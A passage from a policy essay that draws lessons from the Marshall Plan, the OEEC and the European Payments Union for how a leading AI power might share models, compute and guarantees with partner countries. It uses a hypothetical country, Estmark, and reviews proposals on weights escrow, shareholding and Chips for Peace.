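Chips are harder to deal with. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and other machines. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the project will remain exposed to American jurisdiction because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy advanced chips jointly and keep a reserve. That would give Estmark a few more years, but even a partner that passed every drill would eventually need new chips.

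### Letting the partners plan together

In the summer of 1947, the 16 European countries estimated that they would run a dollar deficit of about $29 billion over four years, and they asked the United States for $19 billion. American officials worried that the request would be a shopping list without a common programme. They accepted the plan only after the Europeans made several commitments, including one to create a permanent organisation to carry it out.

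This became the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which began on 16 April 1948, according to the OECD, which replaced it in 1961. Each country sent the OEEC a programme for the coming year, and the OEEC recommended to the ECA how to divide the aid. Its council had to decide unanimously, according to the encyclopedia entry *Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC)*. As the total shrank each year, the members quarrelled over their shares but eventually agreed on a formula.

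The arrangement helped both sides. A government that exaggerated its needs was now taking money from neighbours who could examine its figures. The Americans could leave some of the quarrelling to the Europeans, and the plan seemed less American to the people it was helping. The Congressional Research Service also credits peer pressure within the OEEC with keeping members to their promises. By February 1951 members had removed three-quarters of their quota restrictions on one another's goods, and by the end of 1951 trade within Europe had almost doubled from its 1947 level.

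A modest AI version would give a group of partners one allotment of computing time and model access to divide among themselves. Estmark would have to explain to its neighbours why its hospitals needed more than theirs. The leader would also find it harder to pressure partners one at a time, which Chatham House considers the main advantage of middle powers acting together. It adds that such groups work best when members face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce their own rules.

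*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, makes the far more ambitious proposal that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. It argues that they must otherwise choose between adopting American or Chinese AI, which gives those states power over them, and limiting their use of AI, which may leave them behind those states in wealth and military strength.

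Their project would have a few central research sites, with computing power spread among the members. Governments would supervise it, but appointed managers could act without waiting for all of them to agree. Countries could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and one option is to give each member rights to the models in proportion to its contribution. The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion. It advises treating these figures with caution.

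A group of rich countries could afford those sums once, but staying at the frontier means paying for experiments, failed attempts and a new generation of models every year or so. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. In July the EU opened a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money.

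Leicht thinks this kind of project could do damage by failing slowly. A government that has put several hundred million into a frontier project will keep hearing that it is going well, and may put off negotiating for foreign models until it has little left to bargain with. Abecassis and colleagues reply that even a project that fell short would leave its members with skilled staff, good data and a stronger position in negotiations. The OEEC was likewise useful to Europe long before Europe caught up with the United States. Their reply is fair if the members keep importing AI in the meantime.

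Joint projects also need somebody responsible for results. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a dedicated company, its own finances and binding customer orders, with Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud and data infrastructure. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any single organisation had to deliver. The OEEC had no factories either, but it helped divide billions of dollars, so governments had a reason to attend and argue their case.

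Politics is the larger obstacle to joint planning. In 1947 Washington made such planning a condition of its help, whereas the draft State Department letter of 2026 tells partners to avoid "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings notes that this wording never mentions China and is broad enough to cover a purely European and Asian project. But that is one administration's choice, and nothing about AI prevents a different leader from encouraging its partners to plan together.

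### Accepting competition from those who receive help

Businesses in OEEC countries still could not freely exchange the currencies they earned from exports, such as the kroner a British mill earned by selling cloth in Denmark. In 1950 the OEEC's members created the European Payments Union, which compared what each country owed the others with what they owed it and settled only the difference.

Suppose that in one month British importers owe Danish sellers $10 million, Danish importers owe French sellers $8 million, and French importers owe British sellers $7 million. Paying each debt separately takes $25 million in currency that everyone accepts. Through the European Payments Union, Britain pays in $3 million, Denmark receives $2 million and France receives $1 million. Members could also borrow limited amounts from the union, so a country that owed more than it was owed in one month did not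 have to cut its imports at once. The United States provided $350 million to start the union and another $100 million to help it through its early difficulties.

Members dropped restrictions on one another's goods but kept many restrictions on goods priced in dollars, so Washington was paying for a system that put American exporters at a disadvantage. Even before the union, the ECA had given countries dollars to buy goods from one another that American firms could have supplied. By the end of 1949 it had also approved more than $167 million for European steel mills, most of which used a more advanced process than was usual in Europe.

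This cost American exporters less than it seems, because Europeans had few dollars to spend on American goods anyway. It was also temporary, as Ritschl writes that the union was designed to carry Europe to fully convertible currencies and had largely done so when its members dissolved it in 1958. American generosity had limits too, since Congress required half of all aid goods to travel on American ships. Some historians, whose work Ritschl summarises, think Washington simply lost the argument, because Europe came out of the Marshall Plan as a largely protectionist bloc under French leadership.

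The AI equivalent would be a leader that keeps sharing even when Estmark's government prefers to buy from companies in Estmark or neighbouring countries. Brookings wants middle powers to reserve some of their public purchasing, in fields such as robotics and telecommunications, for one another's suppliers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and one per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the new data centres.

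American advisers disagree about how far to go. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended letting some treaty allies' companies join the American export programme on a reciprocal basis, and using common standards so that customers could change suppliers. The Commerce Department's April 2026 rules gave foreign companies much less. The same month, CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warned that the programme's success might depend on meeting partners' demands for control over their own AI. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, describes Washington as offering sovereignty "on its terms" while many countries try to depend less on the United States.

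The precedent does not extend to frontier AI models. In 1949 a better steel mill in France was a nuisance to steel makers in Pittsburgh, but it strengthened a useful ally. A partner's frontier model might have dangerous abilities that the leader cannot supervise, and the deal is often meant to prevent such models. A leader can more easily tolerate competition in hospital software, robots and general models that are a year or two old.

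Favouring local suppliers can also hurt the partner. Leicht complains that French civil servants lose the first five minutes of meetings to a domestic video-call service, and he expects much greater harm if governments push whole economies onto second-rate AI. Members of the payments union discriminated against dollar goods because they were short of dollars, and could stop when the shortage ended. Estmark would need a similar test for when to stop protecting a local supplier.

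### Binding the leader in advance

The Marshall Plan is a poor model for making a donor keep its promises. Truman asked Congress to support a programme expected to cost about $17 billion over four and a quarter years. Congress authorised $5.3 billion for one year and reconsidered funding three more times. The agreements with individual countries mainly set out what the recipients had to do. The ECA threatened to stop aid to Italy over the country's economic policies, and in April 1950 it withheld aid from Greece.

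Washington kept to the programme mostly because it had political support at home. The administration and a citizens' committee of more than 300 prominent Americans campaigned for it across the country, and over 214 members of Congress had visited Europe by the autumn of 1947. Recipients could manage without firmer guarantees because they kept whatever had already arrived, but a partner with metered access to AI needs them, as the shutdown of June 2026 made clear.

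#### Agreed terms for suspension

Chatham House uses the term "informed dependence" for a middle power that knowingly ties itself to one superpower's AI. Such a country should sign an agreement stating what each side owes the other, what access the country can count on and when either side may suspend the arrangement. It should also monitor the risks and keep the option to leave. Chatham House thinks the United Arab Emirates bargained well because it could offer capital, energy and a useful location in exchange for American models and data centres.

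Estmark's agreement might give it 30 days' notice of any suspension, a written reason and the right to reply before an independent panel. The leader would insist on an exception for emergencies, and would have used it on 12 June 2026. To limit the damage, the agreement could end an emergency suspension after two weeks unless the panel renewed it, and could require the leader to restore Estmark's access when it restored access for its own agencies. Under the second term, allied organisations would have regained Mythos when the first American ones did.

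Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. The seller can raise its prices, ration the service when computing power is short, or cut the country off. Being able to switch suppliers protects a buyer from price increases. Contracts with providers in several countries reduce the risk of rationing, although a seller can always claim that a shortage is beyond its control, as oil exporters have done. Leicht thinks nothing can completely remove the risk of being cut off, so suspension terms would mainly help in ordinary disputes between governments that want to maintain good relations.

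#### Weights in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only if a certain event occurs. The leader could deposit an encrypted copy of its model's weights, which Estmark would receive if the leader broke the agreement by cutting off Estmark's access.

The closest detailed design is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would each hold part of the project's encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to unlock the model. Each founder could also shut down the project's data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States, the strongest member, from taking the finished system for itself, though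 MacAskill proposes the encryption only if it proves technically feasible.

Estmark would want escrow for a different reason, as insurance against losing its service, but escrow has serious drawbacks for that purpose. Estmark would need enough chips to run the model, the leader would have to keep replacing the deposit with newer versions, and nobody could recall a released copy. Depositing only year-old models would be safer, but those would be valuable mainly if companies stopped publishing strong open-weight models.

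#### Shares in the companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests relying on ordinary share ownership. Governments and private investors around the world would buy shares in the leading AI companies, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The companies would also place some of their data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises.

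Bostrom prefers this to a new international body because property law already exists and has powerful defenders. If rich and influential people in many countries own the shares, a government that confiscates them makes enemies abroad and at home.

If Estmark put $4 billion, half of what it would receive under offer (a), into an AI company worth $1 trillion, it would own 0.4% of the company, too little to influence it. If the company's value then rose tenfold, the stake would be worth $40 billion, or $2,000 for each inhabitant, and Estmark would keep it even if the leader had stopped supplying the model. But the shares wouldn't restore the service. Bostrom accepts that the host government might still restrict sales of the best AI abroad, so a shareholder country could grow richer while its hospitals had to use an older model.

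These measures work only if someone can hold the leader to them, and the commitment problem is worst when the leader no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Shares and suspension terms are better suited to the years before then.

### Asking for something that serves both sides

Most of the promises that Marshall aid required, such as stabilising the currency and raising production, were good for the countries that made them. The grants also made unpopular reforms easier for governments to carry out. A few conditions mainly benefited the United States. One let it spend 5% of the counterpart funds on the ECA's expenses in Europe and on scarce raw materials, and this money helped develop nickel mining in New Caledonia and bauxite mining in Jamaica.

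The condition France disliked most concerned Germany. According to Ritschl, Washington tied its aid to an agreement on rebuilding West Germany and to a pause in claims for reparations and war debts. The Americans had to pressure France to accept this. But France benefited too, because Germany had traditionally supplied its neighbours with coal, steel and machinery, and once its industry recovered, those goods could replace shipments from across the Atlantic.

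O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a similar exchange for AI, with a name that echoes Atoms for Peace. Its members would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes;
- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out;
- to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from states that refuse to join.

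Each commitment supports the others. Sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation, and the chip controls stop outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules. A member that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips and software. O'Keefe thinks the recipients should take the lead in deciding what would attract them, which might be cash, cheap access, reserved computing capacity or help with adapting models.

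O'Keefe also recognizes that a country might join, collect its chips and model weights, and then leave. Sharing would therefore have to strengthen the recipients and still be safe if one of them left. Estmark's three offers face the same trade-off between independence and control, which O'Keefe leaves for others to solve.

MacAskill's design would require more of its members but also give them more in return. He models it on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, so the United States would accept a version of the restriction it asked of everyone else. None of the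 three offers to Estmark includes such a promise.

A country that stayed outside but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get a share of a 10% stake in the project, with half the stake divided equally among countries and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Estmark would own roughly 0.04% of the project. If the project were worth $10 trillion, that share would be worth nearly $4 billion, about half the value of offer (a).

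Forethought presents the design as unfinished and its details as almost certainly wrong. MacAskill expects the United States would be more likely to agree if its leaders thought a sudden leap in AI was possible. They would then be willing to bear much larger costs, and US allies might threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, a threat few governments would make today.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), Leicht, Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar make a proposal much closer to current policy. They want the United States to become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative. Left to themselves, companies will sell to the most profitable customers, who may not be the most important partners, so the government should concentrate on treaty allies and a few influential developing countries.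 It would organise companies into groups, send diplomats to address worries about sovereignty, and help finance projects where capital is short.

In a companion essay, Leicht argues on the buyers' behalf that contracts designed to manage his three risks would benefit both sides. An ally that trusts its supply will buy American technology without hesitation, and the prospect of those sales gives American companies a reason to offer good terms. This is probably the best argument that a dependent partner can still get a fair deal, because it relies on the seller's ordinary commercial interest.

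Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives the leader another reason to treat its partners well. It argues that the West can match the scale of China's huge protected market and vast factories only by pooling demand and production. But the Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* warns that buyers may see an American attempt to build a long-term partnership as coercive. Countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to deal with both Washington and Beijing.

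It's also unclear how keen American companies are to take part. The export programme received 78 applications, far fewer than former Commerce Department officials had expected, according to a Politico report cited in GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

The proposal is in tension with the example of the payments union. If American technology becomes embedded before any rival appears, Estmark will find it harder to switch later, and the seller will have less reason to keep its terms attractive. Leicht's advice to sign with several suppliers would help, as long as they are not all subject to the same government.

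Some conditions would clearly serve both sides. If the leader asked Estmark to guard its data centres against theft, report serious accidents and test new models before hospitals used them, Estmark would be safer too. A promise never to build a frontier model is less clearly in Estmark's interest, but it could be worthwhile if the leader accepted limits of its own, or if Estmark's project had no real chance of success.

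The table sets out how well each of the five lessons survives the move from machine tools to AI.

| Lesson | Difference that threatens it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Set a finish line that recipients can reach alone | The frontier keeps moving, and chips need replacing | Altered: test partners on a fixed list of tasks, and expect independence to last only some years |
| Let recipients plan together | The leader may treat joint planning as disloyalty | Intact: partners can still divide aid and buy together if the leader lets them |
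| Accept competition from those helped | A partner's frontier model could be dangerous as well as competitive | Altered: works for applications and older models, but not at the frontier |
| Bind the giver in law and in advance | Congress never bound itself for long, and a much stronger AI leader could ignore its promises | Fails as a precedent, though partners in AI need such guarantees more than Europe did |
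| Ask for something that serves both sides | Marshall aid required recipients to produce more, while AI deals may require them to hold back | Altered: works for security and testing; a ban on building needs limits on the leader too |
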